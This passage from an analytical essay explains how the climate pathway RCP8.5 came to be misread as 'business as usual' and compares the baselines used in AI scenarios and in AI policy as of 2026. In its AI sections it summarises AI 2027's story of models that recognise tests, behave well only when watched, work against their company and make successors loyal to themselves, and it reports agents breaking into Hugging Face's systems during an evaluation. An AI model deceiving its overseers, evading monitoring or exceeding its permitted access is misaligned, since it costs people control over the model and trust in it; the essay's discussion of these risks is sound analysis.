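- the American and Chinese governments have both launched projects of more than $10 billion, or taken similarly drastic steps, to beat each other to a decisive advantage;
- at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, have a binding agreement that restricts the most advanced models.

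This covers more politics than the SSP numbers do, but in few places. The researchers considered and dropped public backlash, defined as the views of American, European and Chinese citizens, and job losses, defined as unemployment in the United States. Their longer list also included a Chinese move against Taiwan. The team names the SSPs as an inspiration, particularly for placing AI within wider patterns of governance and inequality, yet none of its nine factors measures inequality or how well any country is governed.

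The team left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. It says such a future is not unlikely, but that misuse is more relevant to policymakers. A government that could never afford to train such models might see the omitted future as the main one to plan for. The team also ruled out an escalating race between the United States and China before AI can greatly speed up AI research, although governments could start spending merely because they expect that it will.

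The Anthropic Institute model covers only the United States. None of its seven inputs is a law, an election or a government decision, so politics can affect the results only indirectly. For instance, a user who expects regulators or professional bodies to resist AI can enter a lower figure for diffusion, but the model does not include the causes of that resistance. The OECD's four scenarios are based on ratings of the best AI systems anywhere in the world, and these ratings do not describe any society.

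A set of global scenarios built on the share of work done by AI could easily repeat the mistake in the SSP income figures. If AI does 12 per cent of the world's work, measured by wages, it could be doing 12 per cent in every country, or 20 per cent in countries that pay 55 per cent of the world's wages and 2 per cent in the rest. A modeller might assume that the rest would catch up because copying a technology is cheaper than inventing it. The SSP growth teams used the same argument, and power cuts, wars and export controls could all prove that assumption wrong.

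Adding such obstacles later is slow. Petrova and colleagues published their conflict correction in 2023, six years after the original GDP projections, and by then hundreds of papers had relied on the uncorrected figures.

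## How the high-emission pathway came to be called business as usual

For years, researchers misleadingly called RCP8.5, the highest of the four RCPs, "business as usual". The phrase can mean a world without climate policy, a world that keeps its existing policies, or the most likely future. RCP8.5 was a no-policy scenario that its designers chose from near the top of the published range, but some papers presented it as the likely outcome.

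### What RCP8.5 assumed

Riahi, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *RCP 8.5*, describe how their team at IIASA built the pathway from an updated version of A2, the SRES storyline of self-reliant regions and rising population. In their version, the world has 12 billion people by 2100 and an average income of about $20,000 per person in 2005 dollars, well below the median of published scenarios. Countries trade little energy or technology and burn their own fuels.

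Technology improves slowly too. The energy needed to produce a dollar of output falls by 0.5 per cent a year, about half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Over 95 years that difference compounds, so a dollar of output in 2100 takes about 60 per cent more energy than it would at the historical rate.

With so many people and so little gain in efficiency, energy demand almost triples over the century. Easily accessible oil and gas become scarce, their prices roughly double by 2050, and industry starts turning coal into liquid fuel. Renewable energy stays expensive because its costs fall by less than 10 per cent each time capacity doubles. In the scenario described by Riahi and colleagues, coal use rises almost tenfold by 2100. Later accounts usually give a fivefold rise, perhaps because they use a later starting year. Coal use grew by nearly half in the 2000s alone.

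That growth helps explain why the scenario looked less strange when it came out. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) point out in *Factcheck*, an article for Carbon Brief, that global carbon dioxide emissions had just risen by 30 per cent in a decade and that the alternatives to fossil fuels were still expensive in most countries. If the trends of the 2000s had continued for a century, the world would have burned a great deal of coal.

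RCP8.5 was still a high scenario by the standards of its time. *The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011), the overview paper for the set, placed its forcing near the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios, though about 40 others reached a similar level. Most no-policy scenarios had emissions of 15 to 20 billion tonnes of carbon a year by 2100, close to those of RCP6.0. The teams behind the other three RCPs deliberately chose middling assumptions about population and income, but the RCP8.5 team did not.

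### How the label stuck

RCP8.5 was the obvious choice for researchers who wanted to compare a world with climate policy to one without it, because it was the only one of the four pathways that the designers presented simply as a no-policy case. They described RCP2.6 as a mitigation scenario and RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as stabilisation scenarios. RCP6.0 had the emissions of a typical no-policy world, and the overview said it could also serve as a "medium baseline". But the scenario behind it reached its forcing level by cutting emissions, so few people would have looked there for a world without climate policy.

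In the founding paper on RCP8.5, Riahi and colleagues called the pathway a "relatively conservative business as usual case", citing its poor, crowded world with high energy demand. In context, "conservative" probably means cautious about technical progress, but someone outside the field could easily take the whole phrase to mean a cautious estimate of where the world was heading. The paper also used RCP8.5 as a baseline, calculating what it would take to bring its forcing down to 6.0, 4.5 and 2.6 watts per square metre.

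Detlef van Vuuren, who led the 2011 overview of the four pathways, told McSweeney and colleagues in 2026 that calling RCP8.5 business as usual was incorrect and that it was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario". The overview, however, said that none of the pathways was a forecast and that "no likelihood or preference" came with any of them. This rule was meant to stop users from treating a scenario as a prediction, but it also left them without an official statement that the highest pathway was improbable.

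Users couldn't easily have judged this for themselves either. The designers left population and income out of the downloadable files because the four teams' assumptions did not fit together as a set. A climate modeller therefore received a carbon dioxide concentration of 936 ppm for 2100 without the assumptions that produced it, including a population of 12 billion and the amount of coal burned.

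Climate modellers also had a good scientific reason to run the highest pathway. Rainfall and temperature vary naturally, and a large forcing makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from that variation. Suppose that a region's average rainfall naturally drifts by about 5 per cent from one 20-year period to the next, and that each degree of warming adds 2 per cent. Warming of 1.5°C adds 3 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from the drift. Warming of 4.5°C adds 9 per cent, which a few model runs are enough to show.

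People had already applied the label "business as usual" to the highest scenario of 1990 and to IS92a. The RCP designers gave users no middle scenario to treat as a best estimate, but users favoured the highest one instead.

In August 2019, Hausfather reported in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that a sizeable portion of recent studies of climate impacts had focused on RCP8.5. He wrote that people frequently called it business as usual, suggesting that it was likely without a concerted effort to cut emissions. *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) partly blames a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who wrote the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

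The habit spread beyond universities and outlasted RCP8.5. Gavin Schmidt writes that banks and consultants have used the later CMIP6 projections as if they were predictions, and that adaptation planners have often assumed that a particular pathway was the most likely.

Labelling RCP8.5 "business as usual" changes what a study appears to show. Suppose that by 2100 floods in the imaginary river town cost $10 million a year under RCP8.5, $7 million under RCP6.0 and $4 million under RCP2.6. If RCP8.5 is what happens without climate policy, cutting emissions to RCP2.6 saves the town $6 million a year. If a typical no-policy world is closer to RCP6.0, the saving is $3 million. The flood model is the same in both cases, so the choice of baseline alone doubles the estimated benefit of climate policy.

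### The dispute over coal and emissions

Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi published the best-known early criticism in 2017. They argued that RCP8.5's return to coal would require an unprecedented fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, and that such scenarios were "exceptionally unlikely". They also questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal.

The answer depends on what counts as recoverable. Reserves are known deposits that companies can profitably extract at current prices and with current technology, so the figure grows when prices rise or mining gets cheaper. Much more coal than that lies underground. A scenario in which the world burns several times current reserves therefore assumes that mining will improve or prices will rise enough to make the additional coal worth extracting, and that nothing cheaper replaces coal first.

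Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers that assumption a fatal flaw. He has worked on the plausibility of emissions scenarios with Ritchie and with Matthew Burgess, an economist. In the comments below Schmidt's post, a reader quoted Pielke's argument that a scenario needing five times the proven coal reserves "is not plausible by any standard". Pielke said that every RCP and SSP scenario depends on the return to coal. When the reader asked for evidence, he cited a passage in the paper on the CMIP7 scenarios, which says that its new "High" scenario burns far more fossil fuel than current reserves contain. That supports his point about high scenarios but is not evidence about the low ones.

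In 2019 Ritchie and Zeke Hausfather tried to redefine the disputed phrase. They wrote that business as usual now led to about 3°C of warming, instead of 4 or 5°C, partly because the world had started to move away from coal. They used the phrase to mean current trends, whereas for RCP8.5 it had meant no climate policy. A reader who missed the change might think that scientists had cut their estimate of the same thing by a third.

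Hausfather and Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, brought the criticism to a wider audience in a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, which asked researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They wrote that the world of RCP8.5 "becomes increasingly implausible with every passing year", because clean energy was getting cheaper and coal use had levelled off.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway the same year. They found that cumulative emissions, the total emitted over the years, still tracked RCP8.5. Hausfather and Peters disputed this in a published reply. Annual emissions gave a different impression. McSweeney and colleagues show that annual emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s, but then their growth flattened, and over the past decade they have been closer to RCP4.5.

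Cumulative emissions respond slowly to such a change. If two worlds both emit 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the same year, and emissions then stay flat in one but grow by 2 per cent a year in the other, the second world emits 35 per cent more per year after 15 years. Its total over the period is only 15 per cent larger, and the percentage gap is smaller still when emissions from before the two worlds diverged are included.

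Warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, so Schwalm's comparison was reasonable for studies that look a decade or two ahead, although the RCPs hardly differ over that period anyway. It is a poor guide to 2100, because RCP8.5 requires annual emissions to triple. If they stay flat, cumulative emissions will fall behind the pathway even though they have kept pace so far. Most of the studies the critics had in mind were about the end of the century.

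Meanwhile, the case for the highest pathway had changed without most users noticing. RCP8.5 described a crowded world of slow growth and modest incomes, while its 2017 successor, SSP5-8.5, describes a rich world of about 7 billion people in 2100. Both scenarios reach the same forcing through heavy use of fossil fuels, but they describe nearly opposite ways a society could reach it.

### The case for a high scenario

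Pielke, a critic of RCP8.5, writes in a comment on Schmidt's post that exploratory, extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate scientific uses. Schmidt, who dismisses much of the recent criticism as bad faith, gives several examples of such uses.

For its Sixth Assessment Report, the IPCC used a method based on warming levels, averaging the results of climate models at the point when each reached 2°C, 3°C or 4°C, whatever the year. Enough models reached 3°C and 4°C only under SSP5-8.5. A finding about a 4°C world obtained this way does not depend on how likely SSP5-8.5 is, as long as readers know that it describes 4°C of warming and not a particular year.

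Another example is a project comparing ice-sheet models, which used RCP8.5 and RCP2.6 to bracket the possibilities. Even under RCP8.5, none of the models simulated Greenland's ice melting as fast as observed. Schmidt argues that if the models respond too weakly, a forcing that is too strong may give a more realistic result. But this works only if the two errors offset each other, so it is a better reason to improve the ice models than to keep the scenario.

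The argument about feedbacks is stronger. As the planet warms, soils and ecosystems can release more carbon dioxide and methane, which warm it further. The climate may also be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than central estimates suggest. Emissions much lower than those in a high-emission scenario could therefore still lead to its concentrations or temperatures. In his September 2026 analysis, Hausfather estimates about a 3 per cent chance that warming will reach 4°C by 2100 if current policies continue, and a 25 per cent chance by 2150 if emissions persist.

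A city deciding how high to build a sea wall should take that 3 per cent seriously, since a wall that fails once in a century is not much use. This is a reason to study 4°C of warming, but it does not make a fivefold increase in coal use any more likely. A study could use the warming in RCP8.5 without claiming that the scenario shows what happens if there is no climate policy.

Schmidt also objects to critics who treat how often RCP8.5 appears in papers as evidence of misconduct. He has a point, because a count includes both studies that test an ice model and studies that wrongly present a worst case as a forecast. O'Neill and colleagues found that RCP8.5 was the most used pathway, but that finding likewise doesn't show how many of the studies mislabelled it.

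### The judgement of 2026

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, which sets out scenarios for future climate model runs, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that the emission levels of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible". They attribute this to the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. They also say that plausibility is a subjective judgement that changes over time, and that futures outside the range of their scenarios remain possible.

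Their judgement depends on the odd assumption that climate change does no damage to the economy. All seven new scenarios make this assumption because impact researchers add the damage afterwards. As the designers note, it matters most for the highest scenario. A world that warmed by more than 3°C would probably lose some of the economic output that its emissions depend on.

Hausfather ran the highest scenario from each of the last four sets through the same simple climate model, so differences between climate models would not affect the comparison.

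| Highest scenario | Set | Warming in 2100 (°C) | 5–95 per cent range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | SRES, 2000 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.1 |
| RCP8.5 | RCPs, 2011 | 4.9 | 3.7–6.5 |
| SSP5-8.5 | SSPs, 2017 | 4.6 | 3.5–6.2 |
| High | CMIP7, 2026 | 3.3 | 2.6–4.4 |

The top of the range hardly moved for more than two decades, then fell by 1.3°C in one step. A1FI, the fossil-heavy version of A1, initially played a much smaller role than its successors because most climate modelling groups ran only A2 and B2 for the IPCC's 2001 report.

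Emissions differ more than warming does between SSP5-8.5 and High. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are about 126 billion tonnes in SSP5-8.5 and 55 billion in High. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are about 3,820 billion tonnes in High, half the 7,600 billion in SSP5-8.5. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *RCP8.5* (2026), a commentary from a free-market advocacy group critical of RCP8.5, cites Pielke's similar figure of a 53 per cent fall in the total. The placeholder version of High in April was only 41 per cent lower, so the final modelling lowered the top of the range further.

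The High scenario is still dangerous. It passes 2°C of warming in the 2040s and 3°C in the 2080s, and Hausfather gives it about a 60 per cent chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150. For someone planning a dam that has to last until 2150, High is closer to the old worst case than the figures for 2100 suggest.

### Was it ever plausible?

The phrase "have become" implies that RCP8.5 was once plausible, but people who agree that it should be dropped disagree about whether it ever was. Chris Smith, one of the designers of the new set, told McSweeney and colleagues that it was not implausible in 2010 and became so because the world bent the emissions curve. Pielke holds that it was never plausible, because the coal assumption was wrong from the start. The lower range is largely an achievement of policy and technology if Smith is right, and largely the correction of a mistake if Pielke is.

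Hausfather and colleagues take a middle position. They write that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, but that a doubling was possible. They then try to estimate how much of the change is real progress, for which they have to guess what would have happened otherwise. They calculate that current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming in 2100, and their estimate of progress depends almost entirely on the baseline they subtract this from.

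| What the world was heading for | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Warming under current policies (°C) | Implied progress (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCP8.5 | about 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Average of published no-policy scenarios | about 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Climate Action Tracker's 2015 estimate for policies at the time | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

They consider the second row much easier to justify than the first. It agrees with the International Energy Agency's estimate of 3.5°C from before the Paris Agreement. Climate Action Tracker, a project that rates countries' climate policies, uses its own method for both years, so the last row is a separate check. In his September article, Hausfather redoes the estimate with the final scenarios and finds that about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between SSP5-8.5 and current policies is probably real progress. The other 1.0°C reflects a starting point that was never very likely.

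The 0.7°C figure is less reliable than it looks because it treats the average of published scenarios as the expected future. Teams publish scenarios to explore assumptions, so the published set is not a random sample of possible futures. Reading a scenario's percentile in the literature as its probability is a similar mistake. The database is also from 2022, so some of its no-policy scenarios already include cheaper clean energy. Hausfather and colleagues note that this probably makes the estimate of no-policy emissions slightly too low, in which case real progress since 2011 would be somewhat larger.

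The estimate does not separate policy from technology either. Solar power became cheap partly because of American research funding in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies in the 1990s and 2000s, and later investment in China. A strict no-policy baseline would have to exclude this support too, which is much harder than leaving out a carbon tax because nobody knows what solar panels would cost without it.

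### The political use

Politicians in the United States attacked RCP8.5 long before its retirement. In 2018 the White House dismissed a climate report by 13 federal agencies partly because it included the pathway, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Scientists now say this worst-case climate scenario is 'implausible.'* (2026) recounts. The press secretary called it "the most extreme version" and said it was not based on facts. The report had also used less severe scenarios. In 2023 the Heritage Foundation published Project 2025, a set of plans for a second Trump term. It urged the next government to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using unrealistic climate scenarios, and named RCP8.5.

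President Trump's executive order of May 2025, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", listed the federal use of RCP8.5 among its examples of misleading science. It called the pathway a worst case based on highly unlikely assumptions, such as coal use beyond recoverable reserves, and said scientists had warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. Much of this matches what Ritchie, Dowlatabadi, Hausfather and Peters had written. But the order faulted agencies for using RCP8.5 to assess a "higher" warming scenario, which is a fair description of the pathway and does not imply that it is likely.

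A climate report that the Trump administration published the same year made the stronger argument that widespread use of RCP8.5 as a no-policy baseline had created "a bias towards alarm" in research on climate impacts. Hausfather told journalists in 2026 that it was "a reasonable criticism" that people had too often read the pathway as business as usual. The size of that bias is harder to establish, since it depends on how many studies used the pathway as a forecast and how many used it as a test.

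On 16 May 2026, a few weeks after the new scenarios appeared, Trump wrote on his Truth Social site that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its own projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC, which he presumably meant, had not made the scenario and had published nothing calling it wrong. They add that a projection is not wrong merely because the emissions it assumed never happen. Several news outlets repeated the claim, and The Australian said that scientists had "quietly scrapped" their forecasts, although the draft paper had been open to public comment since January 2025.

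The IPCC replied that it does not conduct its own research or run models, and that it "does not own the scenarios described in the mentioned paper". This is correct but easy to misunderstand, because the IPCC wrote its own scenarios until 2000, asked researchers to produce the set that became the RCPs, and then made them famous through its reports. Even journalists who explained RCP8.5 carefully mistook it for the IPCC's own scenario. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that the IPCC seemed poised to retire "its most extreme future emissions scenario", and Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, described the IPCC's "likely elimination" of it.

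The Trump administration's policies resemble the assumptions of High, the new top scenario, which describes a world that rolls back its current climate policies. Hausfather and colleagues note that the administration is rolling back climate policy, restricting new clean energy and ordering coal plants to stay open. They see some irony in its complaint about high-emission scenarios.

### The steps of the misreading

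1. **The designers chose pathways by forcing.** They needed a high one for climate models, and took it from near the 90th percentile of published no-policy scenarios.
2. **They presented only that pathway simply as a no-policy case.** RCP6.0 had emissions close to those of a typical no-policy world, but they described it as a stabilisation scenario.
3. **They withheld the information that users needed to judge it.** They gave no likelihoods, and the download files did not include population or income.
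4. **The RCP8.5 team called it business as usual.** In 2011 its members meant a world without climate policy, and they used the pathway as a baseline for testing such policies.
5. **Climate modellers favoured it for a technical reason.** A strong forcing gave clear results, which then became available to researchers studying crops, floods and health.
6. **Authors and readers changed the meaning of the label.** "No climate policy" became "what will happen without more climate policy", and then simply "what will happen". Banks, consultants and adaptation planners later took projections from the next set as predictions.
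7. **The world changed faster than the scenarios.** Growth in emissions flattened in the 2010s, but the SSP set of 2017 kept a scenario at the same forcing level. Schmidt estimates that updating the pathways takes about a decade.
8. **The correction reached the public late.** Critics had published their objections by 2017, but the designers did not drop the emission levels until 2026, and the president of the United States then presented a routine replacement as a confession.

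## Baselines in AI scenarios

RCP8.5 became "business as usual" when readers mistook a scenario without climate policy for a forecast. AI scenarios could be misread in the same way, because "baseline" can mean a world without AI, AI that stays at today's level, current trends under current rules, or AI that companies build without any safety measures. A government assessing whether a policy works will get a different answer depending on which baseline it uses.

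### Four meanings of "baseline"

Korinek and colleagues measure every result against a hypothetical economy without AI. This baseline is suited to estimating how much AI changes the economy, but not to judging what a government can do about it. In their extreme scenario, US unemployment in 2030 is 11.9 per cent, against 3.8 per cent without AI. If a retraining programme lowered it to 9 per cent, the programme would have cut unemployment by 2.9 points. Measured against the economy without AI, however, it would look like a failure, because unemployment would still be 5.2 points higher.

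The OECD's set includes a frozen scenario, "Progress Stalls", in which Hobbs and colleagues keep the best systems at about their 2025 level while companies continue to find uses for them. Any change by 2030 therefore comes from wider use, which makes the scenario a good baseline for studying diffusion. By June 2026, however, METR's tests had shown that AI could do more than the scenario assumes.

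"Progress Continues" extends the trend instead, and by 2030 AI systems do many professional tasks that take a person a month. But the result depends heavily on which trend a modeller extends. Hobbs and colleagues report that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months. At that rate, a time horizon of two hours in October 2025 grows to 512 hours by mid-2030, or about three months of full-time work. If it doubles every 89 days, the rate METR measured for the period since 2024, it grows to more than a million hours, or over 500 years of work.

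Neither calculation assumes a particular set of rules. Hobbs and colleagues list regulation, public opinion, and the supply of energy and water among the outside influences that could speed up or slow down progress. In their OECD paper, they also use "baseline" more broadly, offering all four scenarios together as a baseline for analysing future developments.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures in which the UK government makes no policy interventions. Departments can add a policy to each future and see how it performs, and the office hopes that the whole government will use the set as a "shared baseline". Other governments do act in these futures. In "Augmented Growth", for example, international standards keep most AI systems secure. What counts as UK intervention is unclear in places. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that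 tests AI models, helped to produce the scenarios, but a strict baseline without UK intervention would have to leave out the institute's tests.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) uses "baseline" for the premises of a scenario. It begins each scenario with a list of "baseline assumptions" and then gives it more than one ending. In "The Plateau", developers run short of good training data, progress slows, and a leading company bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints and AI becomes a cheap, useful tool. In the other, it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model for anyone to download, and a research group breaks its safeguards. After a wave of cyberattacks, the United States, the EU and China ban the open release of the most powerful models. The first ending could not serve as a baseline for measuring the ban's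 effects, because the outcome of the training run also differs.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, tells a detailed story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In October of that year, the public learns from a leaked memo that the company's newest system, Agent-4, appears to be working against it. The story then has two endings, one in which the company races on and one in which it slows down. Because the events before that decision are identical, the endings are easier to compare, and the race ending can serve as a baseline for the slowdown.

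The race ending includes safety measures. OpenBrain has a safety team, uses weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones, and sets traps to see whether a model will misbehave when its actions appear to be unmonitored. A strict no-safety baseline would also be hard to define, because much of the training that makes a model refuse to help a terrorist also makes it follow instructions, and a model without that training would be of little use. Climate researchers face a similar difficulty when they try to estimate what solar panels would cost without decades of subsidies.

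None of these scenario sets removes every safety measure, and none keeps today's rules fixed.

| Source | What serves as the baseline | Policy in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues | An economy without AI | Not modelled |
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Stalls" | Ability frozen at about the 2025 level | Not fixed |
| Hobbs and colleagues, "Progress Continues" | Recent trends in ability | Not fixed |
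| Government Office for Science | Five futures used together | Other governments act, but the UK does not |
| Özcan and colleagues | The premises of each story | Varies between stories |
| *AI 2027* | The race ending | What the writers expect governments to do |

### *AI 2027* as scenario and forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario intended as a forecast. It describes itself as "our best guess" and "one of many possible futures", and states that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail (AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). He says vague claims are more likely to be true, but working through the details has value even when a particular story is unlikely. Each added uncertain event makes the whole story less likely. If a story contains ten independent events, each 80 per cent likely,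 the chance that all ten happen is only 11 per cent.

The date in the title of AI 2027 caused more trouble than the details. When the project began, the lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median forecast of 2027 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive work as well as people can. This meant he saw a 50 per cent chance of AGI by then. By publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, but 2027 was still his mode, the year he thought most likely.

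The most likely year for an event can still have a low probability. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029, and less in each later year. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029, yet there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not arrive in 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, asks whether the team really expects such fast progress and answers "Sort of no". He adds that they kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and "because it would be annoying to change".

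Journalists often missed the distinction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, lists errors in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc, the Daily Mirror and The Washington Post. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". Several articles also compared the old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had reached December 2030, so a reader starting from 2027 would infer a delay of more than three years, but his median had moved by about two and a half. The group's timelines have since become slightly shorter again, according to its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

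Unlike the RCPs, *AI 2027* included likelihoods, but readers still took it for a confident prediction. One reason is that the title contains a year, while the medians were in a footnote. Kokotajlo and his co-writers added a note to the introduction in November 2025, and AI Futures Project concedes that it had not reported the old medians very prominently.

*AI 2027* bases its race ending on what seemed most plausible to its writers, and its slowdown ending on what they thought would most likely leave humans in control, starting from the same point. They consider slowing down the better choice but do not endorse everything that follows from it. In a footnote quoted in a comment on *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, they deny hoping to create a "self-fulfilling-prophecy effect". A politician who took the race ending as inevitable might still conclude that the only choice was to win.

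### A slow future as the default

The opposite mistake is to assume that AI will change little unless something unusual happens. The usual reference for a slow future is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI affects society only after companies turn models into products, people learn to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each step takes time, even if the models improve quickly. They expect the world in 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025".

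Readers have misunderstood this view as well. Interest in the essay rose in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, apparently because readers took the essay as a prediction that AI would stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange, since their argument does not depend on whether models improve. A reviewer on Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, expects the label "normal technology" to lead to "constructive misinterpretation". In a discussion titled *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, one reader worries about overestimating how much change Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

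The slow future also depends on policy. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction". They want institutions to become more resilient, meaning able to adapt quickly to unforeseen harms, and warn that the benefits of AI will take hard work and painful choices. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A government that treated "normal technology" only as a forecast might not do the work that the forecast assumes.

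However, the changes they ask for are modest. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens quotes the original essay's claim that staying in control of AI "does not require drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs". In a version posted on another site, *AI is not normal technology*, she suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. This guess about readers' motives does not bear on whether the essay is right.

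Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write scenarios, saying that such forecasting makes sense only within the worldview of people who expect superintelligence soon. They avoid the false precision of a date, but they leave modellers without figures for 2030 to use as a baseline. Averaging their view with *AI 2027* would not solve the problem. They warn that mixing the two can produce an inconsistent hodgepodge, because the two sides disagree about what causes what as well as about how fast change will come.

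### Whether disaster is the default

Some people argue that AI will end in disaster unless someone intervenes. In *AI 2027*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems to succeed at difficult tasks and reward results that look good.
2. Outside areas with checkable answers, the training cannot tell honest claims from claims that only appear honest, so a system can learn different aims from those its developers intended.
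3. Weaker systems supervise stronger ones, which recognise tests and behave well during them.
4. The company relies on its AI to design the next system, which can be made loyal to the AI instead of the company.
5. A rival is two months behind, so managers with inconclusive evidence of danger are reluctant to stop.

None of this requires anyone to want a disaster. Alexander also thinks well-behaved AI would not solve every problem. Astral Codex Ten describes a world in which power ends up "by default" with a small group of technology oligarchs and US officials.

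The second step is among the least certain. The writers acknowledge that researchers have reached no consensus on what goals early AGI systems might have, and they chose one hypothesis to keep the story concrete. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the argument on other grounds. They think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, because many of the limits on it can be placed outside the system. A bank, for example, can require a human signature for every large transfer, however capable the software that requests it.

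Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object more generally to writers who treat AGI as a substance that will dissolve human institutions. The objection only partly applies to *AI 2027*, because Congress, the White House and the press all respond in the story, though too late or too weakly.

An argument about what would happen without intervention is also different from a forecast, because people usually respond to visible harm. The Government Office for Science writes that AI "could" cause serious and possibly existential harms without government intervention, which leaves open how likely those harms are and how much intervention would be enough to prevent them.

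An incident in July 2026 bears on both sides of this dispute. OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it, but this harm came from an evaluation. However, Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days and OpenAI moved to contain its agents, so people regained control. The companies then tightened their own rules, which makes it harder to define current policy.

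### Current policy on 7 October 2026

A current-policy baseline for AI needs a date and a list of the measures in force on that date. On 7 October 2026, the firmest measures were laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models since August 2025, and the makers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

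In the United States, California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, as the legal site Mondaq reported in April 2026. The baseline therefore needs a rule for laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. Federal policy is looser, and the Government Office for Science describes it as "growth-first".

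Most other measures are voluntary:

- On 29 September 2026, President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it.
- Companies have their own safety frameworks, which they can rewrite. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.
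- Companies also paused some of their work after incidents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had stopped training its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

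The pauses show why the date matters. In a baseline frozen on 20 August, OpenAI's largest run would stay on hold until 2030. A baseline frozen on 5 September would include no such pause, because the run had restarted and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, was already reaching customers. In a baseline frozen on 30 September, training of OpenAI's best models would stop for four years, and a current-policy scenario would resemble "Progress Stalls".

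A baseline that froze current behaviour would extend a pause of several weeks to 2030, which nobody expects. Modellers could instead freeze the rule behind the pause, for example that a company stops after a serious incident and restarts once it trusts its safeguards. But only the company can judge when it trusts them. Anthropic's rule also depends on how far ahead of its competitors it is, like a carbon tax that lapses whenever a neighbouring country's tax is lower. The same written policy could therefore lead to a pause in one year and none in the next.

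The effect of a law can change while its text stays the same. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level GPT-4 had already passed. A developer whose latest model used a tenth of that would cross the threshold in less than two years if it increased its training compute fourfold each year. The law would therefore cover more developers over time, but it would miss some dangerous models if smaller models came to pose the same risks.

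### Frozen, strengthened and rolled back

Because a single current-policy scenario depends so much on its date, three variants would be more informative. They could look like this:

| Measure | Frozen | Strengthened | Rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The Commission enforces the existing duties | The EU adds compulsory outside testing before release | The EU suspends the duties |
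| US state laws | California's law stays and New York's starts on time | Congress passes a stricter national law | Congress overrides both |
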